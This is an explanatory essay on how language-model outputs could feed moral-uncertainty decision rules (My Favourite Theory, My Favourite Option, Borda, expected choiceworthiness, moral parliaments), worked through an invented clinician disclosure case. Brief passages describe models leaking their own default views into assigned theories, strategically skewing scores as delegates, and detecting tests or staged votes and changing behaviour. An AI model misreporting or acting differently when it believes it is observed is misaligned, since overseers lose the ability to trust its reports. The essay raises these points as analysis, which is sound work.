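# Using AI Models' Arguments from Several Ethical Theories to Decide under Moral Uncertainty

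## What is the model being asked to do?

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory is right, as opposed to not knowing the facts. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the examples of a person who doesn't know what to wear because they are unsure whether it will rain, and a person who doesn't know what to have for dinner because they are unsure whether eating meat is wrong. A weather forecast would help the first person, but nothing comparable would help the second. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all this and may still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

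Someone in Alice's position usually finds several theories plausible, some more than others. A person's credence in a theory is their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, and their credences across all the theories sum to 1. MacAskill and colleagues use precise numbers for convenience and think imprecise credences would work as well. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) mostly treat credence instead as the share of a population that wants a theory applied, so 0.5 means half the people want it applied. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

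Three kinds of theory are enough for most purposes here. According to utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. According to duty-based (deontological) ethics, some obligations and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would produce better results. Care ethics starts from relationships, and on this view the morality of an action depends on how it responds to the needs of the particular people involved.

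An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, expressed as a number where the theory allows one. An aggregation rule combines several theories' verdicts, and the credence in each theory, into one decision. There are many such rules, and they get more attention than the verdicts themselves. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove results about how various rules behave but take no position on how to obtain the theories' scores. Szabo and Modgil also set that question aside. But someone has to produce the scores, and books of moral philosophy don't contain utilitarian scores for new cases.

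A user can name an ethical theory and a case, and a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in prose, will return an argument, a ranking or a score in seconds. This is a framework-conditioned answer. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that grades how models reason about moral dilemmas, tests such answers in a section of 150 scenarios. In each one, the model is instructed to reason and decide based on a theory, then given the theory's definition and the scenario. The section covers utilitarian, Kantian and virtue ethics and two theories of moral agreement. It doesn't cover care ethics, so a model's scores on it are not direct evidence of how well the model can argue as a care ethicist.

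### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A clinician's patient has a dangerous infection and has not told his partner. The clinician can tell the partner now (option A), give the patient a deadline and then tell the partner (option B), or keep silent (option C). Suppose everyone agrees on the facts, including how the infection spreads and what the partner already knows. MacAskill and colleagues generally make the same simplification because it leaves only the moral disagreement to deal with.

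| | Credence | A: tell now | B: deadline, then tell | C: keep silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 0.45 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Duty of confidentiality | 0.35 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Care ethics | 0.20 | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| The model's own default view | none | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The utilitarian scores reflect the danger to the partner, which an immediate warning reduces most. The duty of confidentiality requires the clinician to stay silent, and B gets half marks because it gives the patient time to tell the partner himself. The care ethics scores are based on protecting the clinician's relationship with the patient, so going straight to the partner scores lowest and the deadline, which keeps the patient involved, scores highest. Another care ethicist could reasonably put the partner's needs first and reverse much of that row. The duty of confidentiality is a single consideration rather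 than a complete moral theory, but MacAskill and colleagues explicitly allow credences in partial views of that kind.

In this case, we assume that each theory's scores run from 0 for its worst option to 100 for its best. A real model asked three separate questions might use a different range for each.

The bottom row shows the model's answer when it isn't assigned a theory. This row has no credence and isn't used in the calculation. It matters because the model's own leaning may influence its answers in the rows above, and here the model strongly favors silence.

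### From the case to a decision

Someone first has to fix the list of options. MacAskill and colleagues require the list to be complete and the options to exclude one another. What is on the list can change the moral question. Szabo and Modgil give the example of a self-driving car in a tunnel. In a simulation, it must either kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger, and people judge that it should swerve. On a real road, the tunnel may be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, with some risk of injury to the passenger and a serious injury to one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that sacrificing the passenger is then no longer strictly required, although a utilitarian would still prefer it. Option B similarly changes the clinician's choice, and a prompt that offered only "tell" or "keep silent" would leave it out.

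Next the model answers the case once for each theory, and its answers can depend heavily on how the request is worded. The definition of Kantian ethics in *MoReBench* includes a duty not to violate other people's rights and a duty to promote their well-being, so a model working from it might give significant weight to the partner's safety. A model told to defend the duty of confidentiality is much less free to do so. Anyone who wants the second row of the table therefore has to request it specifically.

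It also matters whether the model reasons before or after choosing an action. For *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to build a set of reasoning examples from 680 two-option dilemmas and three theories. They considered having the model start from an action and find the theory that could best justify it. They chose instead to have it reason from a theory and then pick an action, because they thought this reflects each theory's own thinking more faithfully. Their utilitarian instructions therefore start from the question of what outcomes to produce, and their duty-based instructions from what one's obligations are and what one should never do. The clinician's case supports this choice. It is easy to write a utilitarian justification of silence, on the grounds that patients who fear exposure stay away from clinics and untreated infections spread. This may even be a decent argument,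 but it would show only that a utilitarian could defend C, and the procedure requires knowing which option the theory favours and by how much.

The prose then has to be converted into something a rule can use, usually a ranking, a score or a prohibition. An and Du mark an action 1 if it fits the theory and 0 if it does not. Newberry and Ord use a similar format in an example about a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has credence in four moral views, each of which marks every dish as permissible or impermissible. Newberry and Ord point out that this is too little information for a credence-weighted sum, because the marks don't show how much worse one dish is than another. The opposite problem arises when a model arguing from confidentiality concludes that the clinician must never disclose. Whoever records that prohibition as 0 out of 100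 is choosing how to translate it.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) shows that such a translation can change which options count as permissible even when the evaluation stays the same. Its example is a moderation system deciding whether to remove a post with the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. On the paper's list of morally relevant factors, removing the post gets one favourable mark and one unfavourable, and leaving it up gets two favourable and one unfavourable. If an option needs two favourable marks to be permissible, only leaving the post up qualifies. If any unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

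Credences are needed at this point, but they don't have to come from the model. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which trained simple software agents to act on several theories at once, takes credences as fixed in advance, based on either the system designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected.

Then the rule does its work. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness. For the clinician the sums are:

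- A: 0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 45
- B: 0.45 × 60 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.20 × 100 = 64.5
- C: 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.20 × 65 = 48

So B wins by 16.5 points over silence, even though care ethics, which has the smallest credence, is the only theory that ranks it first. If B is removed and the other scores stay the same, silence wins by 48 to 45. Other rules need different inputs. In a moral parliament, for example, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and they bargain and vote on its behalf. *Automated Parliaments*, an online essay, proposes using AI models as the delegates.

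The last step is to output the decision. If the assessment leaves no permissible option, Baum and Slavkovik suggest that a system could choose the least objectionable option, ask a human, or postpone the decision.

### Advice, decisions and rewards

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that language models increasingly serve both as moral advisors and as agents that make ethical decisions themselves. *MoReBench* tests both roles. The model is an advisor in 58.6% of the main 1,000 scenarios and an agent in the rest, and the instructions to the experts who write the grading criteria treat the two roles differently. An answer to someone seeking advice may sometimes end by explaining the trade-offs between several defensible options, while the criteria for the agent role more often call for a definite answer.

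A clinician who wants advice may find the three arguments more useful than the 64.5. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that artificial moral assistants should give the user all the moral considerations needed for an informed decision. The user can then weigh them and might skip the aggregation rule. Reading the arguments also makes bad input less harmful, because a clinician has a fair chance of noticing the problem when a supposedly utilitarian argument dwells on the patient's privacy and barely mentions the partner.

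When a decision is automated, nobody reads the arguments before it takes effect. Clinic software, for example, might notify the partner or withhold the notification, depending on which option has the highest sum. The arguments may be logged, but only the scores affect the decision. If the model gives A a utilitarian score of 40 when the theory would give it 100, the software uses the 40 as if it were correct.

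The model's output can also serve as a reward for training another model. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Ecoffet and Lehman show that MEC fits this setting directly if the theories share a scale. The reward for an action is then the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores for it. They used hand-written scores and small grid worlds based on trolley problems, without a language model. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) first train an agent on its ordinary task, then fine-tune it with moral feedback from a language model in place of the usual human feedback.

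The clinician makes a single choice between whole options, such as A, B and C, which are what philosophers' theories compare. Ecoffet and Lehman stress that an agent in training instead takes many small actions, which shape the moral situations it meets later. A reward that favours B in this one case could well teach an agent a general habit of setting deadlines, including for infections where a day's delay is too long. Any error in the scores also becomes part of the habit, after people have stopped looking at the case that produced it.

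Whatever the use, the framework-conditioned answers that go into the rule can fail in three ways. First, they can be unfaithful to the assigned theory, because some of what the model presents as utilitarian or care-ethical reasoning comes from its own default view. The share that comes from the default view is called leakage. Second, faithful answers may still not be comparable. A utilitarian 100 and a confidentiality 100 may not represent equally high stakes, and Newberry and Ord note that there is no widely accepted method for comparing the two. Third, answers can be strategically skewed, as when a model speaking for one theory inflates its favourite option's score, or overstates its case, to win.

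## What does each decision rule need from the model?

MEC uses every number in the clinician's table and leads to the deadline. Other rules use less of the table, so they need less from the model, and some of them lead to a different choice. Philosophers mostly discuss My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda count and MEC.

### Following one theory

Under My Favourite Theory (MFT), a person follows the theory T in which they have the highest credence, C(T), and chooses an option that T permits. The clinician has the highest credence, 0.45, in the utilitarian theory, whose best option is A, so the clinician tells the partner now.

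This rule only needs the model to correctly identify the option that the utilitarian theory ranks first. The model could badly misjudge how far the deadline falls behind that option without changing the decision, and nobody would need to ask it about confidentiality or care. The rule also doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on different theories. Gustafsson (2022) remarks in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already follow a rule like this, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

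One verdict isn't always enough, though. Suppose the favourite theory permits two options and a less credible theory forbids one of them. MacAskill and colleagues point out that MFT then treats the two as equally good, although only one carries any risk of being wrong. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fixed this in 2014 by using the second most credible theory to break such ties, and then the third if necessary. With this fix, the model has to report every option the favourite theory permits, and sometimes what other theories permit as well.

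A more serious problem is that MFT depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the clinic's software prompts the model for two utilitarian answers, one from a version that counts pleasure and one from a version that counts satisfied preferences, and divides the 0.45 equally between them. Both versions give the options the same scores as before. But each now has a credence of only 0.225, so the duty of confidentiality, at 0.35, becomes the favourite theory and the clinician keeps silent, even though nobody's moral beliefs have changed. Newberry and Ord give a more extreme case, in which someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism, the view that people should do what is best for themselves. Under MFT, this person should follow egoism, even where they are 90% sure that doing so is wrong. When a model supplies the answers, the theories counted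 are the ones in the prompts, and whoever writes the prompts may have no particular reason to include one version of utilitarianism rather than two.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories are versions of the same theory only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a situation where they give different prescriptions. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of it, and 2% in utilitarianism. The test treats the 98 versions as separate theories, so under MFT she has to follow utilitarianism even where every one of them opposes it. Gustafsson answers that this seems wrong only if the 98 versions belong together or if one is already adding up the credence behind each option.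 In the first case, he argues, there is a natural way to group theories, and MFT can use it. In the second, the critic is relying on a rival rule with problems of its own. This may be a fair defence of MFT, but someone writing prompts still needs to know what the natural grouping is.

### Adding up permissions

Under the rival rule, My Favourite Option (MFO), one chooses the option most likely to be permissible. For each option o, one sums C(T) × P(T, o) over the theories, where P(T, o) is 1 if theory T permits the option and 0 otherwise. If each theory permits only its best option, telling now gets 0.45, silence gets 0.35 and the deadline gets 0.20, so the clinician again tells the partner now. Splitting the utilitarian theory makes no difference, because 0.225 and 0.225 still add up to 0.45.

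The model now has to say whether each option is permissible under each theory, which takes nine yes-or-no answers. These answers can go wrong because "permissible" has two meanings. MacAskill and colleagues define a permissible option as one that no other option beats, but people also use the word for options that are good enough. Under the second meaning, if a model arguing as a care ethicist judged the deadline better but silence acceptable, silence would get 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and win. The prompt therefore has to specify which meaning to use.

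Even correct answers leave something out, as Newberry and Ord show with Kira and her dinner. Her four views and credences are:

| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only humans matter | 0.40 | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter, clams barely do | 0.30 | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Animal Welfare: all animals matter | 0.10 | wrong | wrong | permissible |
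| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 0.20 | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Credence that the dish is permissible | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Kira would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. MFT leads to the pork pie and MFO to the linguine. The table uses the same word for choosing the curry on the Human Welfare view, which is wrong only because Kira would enjoy her dinner a bit less, and for choosing the pie on the No Pork view, which breaks an absolute prohibition. Newberry and Ord think a rule sensitive to stakes would plausibly lead to the curry.

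This could happen with the following invented scores. The curry scores 0 on every view. The pie scores 3 on Human Welfare and −100 on the other three views. The linguine scores 2 on Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare, 0 on No Pork and −50 on Animal Welfare. The credence-weighted sums are −58.8 for the pie, −3.6 for the linguine and 0 for the curry, so the curry wins even though it is the dish least likely to be permissible. If the linguine scored −10 on Animal Welfare instead, it would win with 0.4. A model supplying these numbers would therefore have to be roughly right about how bad it is to kill a plate of clams on Animal Welfare, a view in which Kira has only 0.10 credence.

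Gustafsson doesn't accept that such examples refute MFT. The objection relies on the claim that more is at stake on one theory than on another, which requires comparing amounts of value across theories, so it can't be stated if such comparisons make no sense. He thinks they look arbitrary because theories typically don't specify how their evaluations relate to those of other theories.

But he rejects MFT, for a reason that needs no such comparison. Suppose someone has 0.5 credence in each of two theories and is about to learn of an argument that will move one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. If the argument favours the first theory, they will face a choice between a bold option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option worth 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, the bold option's values are reversed. MFT leads to the bold option in both cases. If the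 first theory is true, the expected value of this policy is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe is worth 4. The same holds if the second theory is true, so both theories rate the policy as worse than playing safe. It is odd that the argument also determines which choice the person faces, but Gustafsson constructs a more complex case that avoids this. He argues that the problem extends to MFO and to the Borda count. The objection is serious for software that handles many cases and revises its credences along the way.

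### Using rankings and scores

The Borda count comes from voting. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that an option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options that the theory ranks lower. To combine theories, one multiplies each score by the credence in the theory and adds up the results. With B(T, o) for the Borda score, the rule is to choose the option with the highest sum of C(T) × B(T, o). For the clinician:

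- A: 0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.9
- B: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.2
- C: 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.9

The deadline wins because no theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues think this kind of broad support should count. In their example, a judge named Julia can convict a man she believes innocent, call a retrial, or acquit him, which would set off a deadly riot. She has 35% credence in a utilitarian view that ranks conviction first, then the retrial. She has 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks the retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in a duty-based view that ranks acquittal first, then the retrial. MFT and MFO both lead to conviction. Under the Borda rule the retrial wins with 1.34, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

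The Borda count suits theories that rank options without specifying how far apart they are. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably like this. In Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which of the two differences is larger. For such a theory, the model needs to provide only a ranking, because scores would add information that the theory doesn't contain.

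Voting theorists often prefer methods that pick the option that beats every other option head to head, if one exists. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods for moral uncertainty because raising one's credence in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander raises her credence in one of five theories from 1/16 to 5/20, and one such method switches from the option that this theory ranks second to the one it ranks third.

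The Borda count is sensitive to how the options are divided up, an objection that MacAskill and colleagues discuss. Suppose the model drafts the clinician's options and includes two deadlines, 48 hours and 72 hours, which every theory ranks equally. The totals are now 1.35 for telling now, 1.25 for silence and 1.20 for each deadline, so the clinician tells the partner now. Subtracting a point for every option ranked higher corrects for the ties, and the deadlines then win again, with 0.4 each against −0.3 for telling now and −0.5 for silence. Anyone using the Borda count with a model should therefore check the list of options for near-duplicates before looking at the rankings.

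MEC has the same form as the Borda count, but uses CW(T, o), the option's choiceworthiness on the theory, in place of B(T, o). It requires two things of the scores. First, the differences between one theory's scores must mean something. MacAskill and colleagues explain this through choices that involve risk. If, on some theory, saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two, then on that theory the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from one to two. Likewise, the utilitarian 60 for the deadline means that it is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of telling now and a 40% chance of silence. A user could ask the model about that gamble directly and check whether the answer matches the score. Second, a point must mean the same on every theory, which no prompt about a single theory can establish.

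The main argument for MEC is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard advice there is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability, whether the facts concern biology or the weather, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to switch methods just because the uncertainty is moral. In their example, Susan is a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne all of it would bring her to a welfare of 50, giving Charlotte all of it would bring her to 100, and splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan is certain that welfare simply adds up, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and the view that it counts for nothing. The expected values are 50 for Anne, 50 for Charlotte and 73.5 for splitting, so MEC recommends splitting.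 MFT and MFO can't recommend it, since it isn't the best option on either view, and the Borda count gives all three options the same total. Only MEC takes into account that splitting is nearly the best option on both views.

### What a wrong answer does to each rule

| Rule | What the model must supply | A: tell now | B: deadline | C: silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | The best option on the most credible theory | – | – | – | A |
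| MFO | A yes or no for each option on each theory | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | A |
| Borda count | A full ranking from each theory | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | B |
| MEC | Scores in the same unit from all theories | 45 | 64.5 | 48 | B |

Newberry and Ord describe MFT, MFO and MEC as steps of increasing complexity and note that more complex rules are harder for people to use. A model removes most of that difficulty, since it can produce nine scores about as easily as one verdict. But a rule that uses more of the model's answer needs more of that answer to be right. Suppose the model got the utilitarian theory's order and proportions right but compressed its scores to 20, 12 and 0. The first three rules would give the same results. The MEC sums would be 9 for telling now, 42.9 for the deadline and 48 for silence, so MEC would lead to silence instead.

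A model will also produce scores for any theory if asked, even one like Kant's that may not support them, so getting scores from a model is no evidence that MEC applies.

The simpler rules are not always safer, however. If the model gives the wrong utilitarian verdict, MFT follows it, because no other verdict can offset the mistake. The Borda count can also magnify an error, because a ranking turns a one-point gap into a full place. Suppose the model mistakenly scores the deadline 64 instead of 100 on the care view, just below silence at 65. Silence then wins the Borda count by 1.1 to 1.0. The deadline still wins under MEC, by 57.3 to 48, because MEC counts a one-point gap as one point.

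It makes sense to ask the model for scores and derive the rankings and verdicts from them, because all four rules can then use the same answers. If the rules agree, the decision probably doesn't depend on the finer details of the scores. In the clinician's case the rules disagree, so the scores for the deadline are worth checking.

### An early implementation

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that machines could decide by a version of MEC. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki built such a system in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) and described it as the first implementation, but Ecoffet and Lehman had built agents three years earlier, without a language model.

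Takeshita and colleagues built their system from three copies of DeBERTa-v3, an older kind of language model that classifies text and doesn't write it. They trained each copy further on a different part of the ETHICS dataset, covering utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled the examples. The utilitarian copy scored each action directly. The duty-based copy estimated the probability that the action was permissible for a human being. The virtue copy compared the action with 695 words for character traits and scored it by how positive or negative the best-fitting word was.

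These numbers have no common unit, so the procedure adjusted them before adding them up. For theories that only rank options, it replaced the numbers with a Borda count corrected for ties. It then normalised each theory's scores by dividing them by their standard deviation, and added them with equal weights. Takeshita and colleagues justified the equal weights with a survey of philosophers in which 32% favoured consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), 31% duty-based ethics and 37% virtue ethics.

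The combined system was right 82.3% of the time on the part of ETHICS that covers common-sense morality. On their own, the utilitarian copy scored 76.5%, the duty-based copy 71.5% and the virtue copy 77.1%, while guessing would score 50%. The improvement is hard to interpret because combining several imperfect classifiers often raises accuracy, whatever they have learned. Agreement with common sense is also an odd target for a system that, according to Takeshita and colleagues, is meant to avoid relying on common sense where it is mistaken.

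Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the system with Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. The combined system matched the students' judgments on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and Delphi matched them on 13, too small a difference to mean much. All three students thought neither system would help an ethics expert, and two thought neither would help anyone else, because neither gave reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had hoped that showing the three theories' separate outputs would serve as a kind of explanation, but the students didn't think it did.

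The biggest weakness was in the training data, because the crowdworkers who produced the utilitarian examples rated the well-being of only the person in the sentence, not of everyone affected. In the clinician's case, a model trained this way might consider only the patient and score silence highest, and the system would treat that as the utilitarian view. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and that they never tested the system on moral dilemmas. A current language model can write out its reasons, which answers the students' complaint, but it can still use the wrong definition of a theory.

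### The case against hedging

Some philosophers think the whole exercise is misguided. Elizabeth Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) and Brian Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) argue that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, regardless of their credences in the others. If utilitarianism is true, the clinician ought to tell the partner now, however plausible the duty of confidentiality seems. In the interview, MacAskill says that many philosophers, perhaps most, reject any "ought" that takes such uncertainty into account, a position he considers silly.

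Weatherson's best-known objection is that hedging is a kind of fetishism, because a good person cares about the partner's safety and the patient's trust, not about avoiding wrongness as such. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care about both, and that someone who didn't mind at all whether their actions were wrong would be lacking something. They also point out that Weatherson concedes it isn't fetishistic to avoid an action because it might be, say, cowardly. A person who is unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice then has a reason to avoid macho behaviour, which is a form of hedging. The clinician could likewise be unsure whether respect for the patient matters more than protecting the partner, without thinking about wrongness in the abstract.

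A further objection is that someone who is unsure which theory is true can also be unsure which decision rule is right, then how to choose between rules, and so on without end. The clinician faces a version of this, since two rules lead to A and two to B. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people can't be uncertain at infinitely many levels, so there is always some level at which they can stop and act. They add that anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same puzzle, whatever they think about moral uncertainty. This is a reasonable answer to the regress, but the clinician still has to choose among the four rules. MacAskill and colleagues base that choice on the information the theories provide. They recommend MEC where scores are comparable and the Borda count where there are only rankings.

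Harman objects that someone who sincerely believes a wrong action is required already cares too little about the features that make it wrong, so a false moral belief doesn't excuse them from blame. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses nobody, and mention Hitler as the obvious example. But they think Susan deserves praise for splitting the medicine, because she has considered all the evidence she can get and still doesn't know how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters.

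Susan's case is also their best evidence that "ought" has two senses. She is certain that splitting is slightly wrong, because both of her theories say so. Yet splitting seems sensible, and concluding this gives her no reason to change her mind about either theory. If "ought" had only one sense, her conclusion would contradict both theories. The argument is persuasive for anyone who shares the intuition that Susan should split the medicine. Harman and Weatherson can still reply that the sensible act and the right act are different, and that morality concerns only the right act. But "do what is right" doesn't help a clinician who has to act today without knowing what is right.

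If the sceptics are correct, the clinician cannot use a credence-weighted sum to determine what they ought to do. The model could still help the clinician work out which theory is true, but through its arguments, not its scores.

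## Can language models act as delegates in a moral parliament?

MFT, MFO, the Borda count and MEC all take the theories' verdicts as fixed and combine them with a formula. In a moral parliament, representatives of the theories can also respond to one another and suggest options that nobody had listed. Nick Bostrom came up with the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He presented it briefly and informally in 2009, and Newberry and Ord gave the first full account in 2021. The idea appeals to software developers because language models will readily argue for whatever position they are given.

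### How the parliament decides

A parliament of 100 delegates, allocated in proportion to the clinician's credences, has 45 utilitarians, 35 defenders of confidentiality and 20 care ethicists. They negotiate before voting, and can introduce new options, agree to support a compromise, or trade a vote on one question for a vote on another. Each delegate then votes for one option.

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a group with more than half of the delegates can ignore everyone else. Under proportional chances, even a small group's votes change the options' chances of winning, so the majority has a reason to bargain with it. But the lottery will sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the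 delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes.

Suppose the clinician's delegates don't negotiate and each votes for their own theory's best option. Telling now then has a 45% chance, the deadline 20% and silence 35%. The lottery's value on each theory is the average of that theory's scores, weighted by these chances:

- Utilitarian theory: 0.45 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.35 × 0 = 57
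- Duty of confidentiality: 0.45 × 0 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.35 × 100 = 45
- Care ethics: 0.45 × 0 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.35 × 65 = 42.75

Getting the deadline for certain is worth 60, 50 and 100 points to the three delegates, so each should prefer it to the lottery. This conclusion doesn't require comparing one theory's points with another's.

But each group can gain by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. If the 45 utilitarian delegates promise to vote for the deadline and then vote for telling now, the lottery is worth 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 60 = 78 to them, compared with 60 for keeping their word. The confidentiality delegates can raise their result from 50 to 67.5 in the same way. If both groups do this, their results return to 57 and 45. Newberry and Ord include deals in the negotiation but don't discuss how to enforce them. Software can easily enforce them by recording each deal and casting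 the votes accordingly.

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. For example, if care ethics is left out and the utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.70 and confidentiality 0.30, telling now wins under MEC with 70, against 57 for the deadline. In the parliament, the 30 confidentiality delegates can offer to vote for the deadline if 35 of the 70 utilitarians do the same. The lottery then gives telling now a 35% chance and the deadline 65%, which raises its value from 70 to 74 for the utilitarians and from 30 to 32.5 for the confidentiality delegates. The deadline wins the vote by 65 to 35.

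But if the deadline were worth only 45 on each theory, MEC would never choose it, whatever the credences. Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could choose it. Delegates who value a lottery at its average would prefer the lottery, though, because with equal credences it is worth 50 to each side.

The parliament also avoids some problems of the simpler rules. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions changes nothing as long as both favour the same options, because delegates vote as individuals. A theory gets no extra delegates for treating the stakes as enormous, which protects against fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence decides the outcome. Strong objections still matter, because delegates can bargain over them. In Kira's parliament, the delegates of three views would bargain hard to keep others from voting for the pork pie, and the Animal Welfare delegates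 would do the same about the clams. Nobody objects strongly to the lentil curry, which Newberry and Ord think would probably win.

### Delegates who must not know the rules

Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the fake lottery, at least over time. Because their parliament is imaginary, they stipulate that the delegates don't know. They add that a similar stipulation could get around the incentive to misreport preferences, which most voting systems create. When the delegates are language models, whether they believe in the lottery and report honestly are questions of fact that can't be settled by stipulation. A later section covers misreporting, but the false belief is already a problem here.

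A developer can write in the prompt that a lottery will decide, but the model may not act as if this were true. Newberry and Ord's paper is public and explains the trick, so a model may well have learned about it in training. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, mention several studies in which models could tell they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Such a model might also recognise a staged vote. Delegates that remember earlier cases can observe that the most popular option always wins.

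In the clinician's case the damage would probably be small, because no theory has a majority, and in a straight vote the deadline beats telling now by 55 to 45 and silence by 65 to 35. But if the credences were 0.51, 0.39 and 0.10, the lottery would be worth 57, 44 and 35.35 to the three groups. All three would still prefer the deadline, so delegates who believed in the lottery would have a reason to agree on the deadline. If the delegates knew the real rule, the 51 utilitarians would vote for telling now and win.

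The clinic could avoid deceiving the delegates by actually holding the lottery. But it would then treat identical patients differently and, when negotiations failed, sometimes choose an option with little support. Ecoffet and Lehman, who considered voting rules for their software agents, also warn that rules with a random element have significant problems.

Another way is to have the software compare options with the lottery, without using the delegates' beliefs. It already has each theory's scores, so it can calculate the lottery's expected score under each theory and look for options that score higher on all of them. Delegates would still be useful for drafting options and arguing for scores, but the result would not depend on what they think the voting rule is.

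### Cycles and bundles

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major theoretical defect of their proposal. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever option the parliament chooses, most delegates would prefer another.

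The order in which software compares the options can therefore determine the answer. If a program compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C wins. If it starts with B and C and then compares the winner with A, A wins. In this example, the option compared last always wins. The clinician's case has no such cycle, because the deadline beats both alternatives, but a developer can't always count on that.

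Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about voting rules without a random element. Such a rule should never choose an option if every theory ranks a particular alternative above it, and its choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything, always meets both conditions. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that designers have to break one of the conditions in whatever way does the least harm in their application. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily means accepting intransitivity. They rely on Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about facts is too reckless, too timid or intransitive.

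Deciding cases one at a time causes a related problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Jenny, who has to make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and in common-sense morality. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and extinction risk is a far better use of the money than homelessness. On common-sense morality, giving to the homeless is slightly better, and killing is far worse than letting die. The scores for each combination are:

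| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

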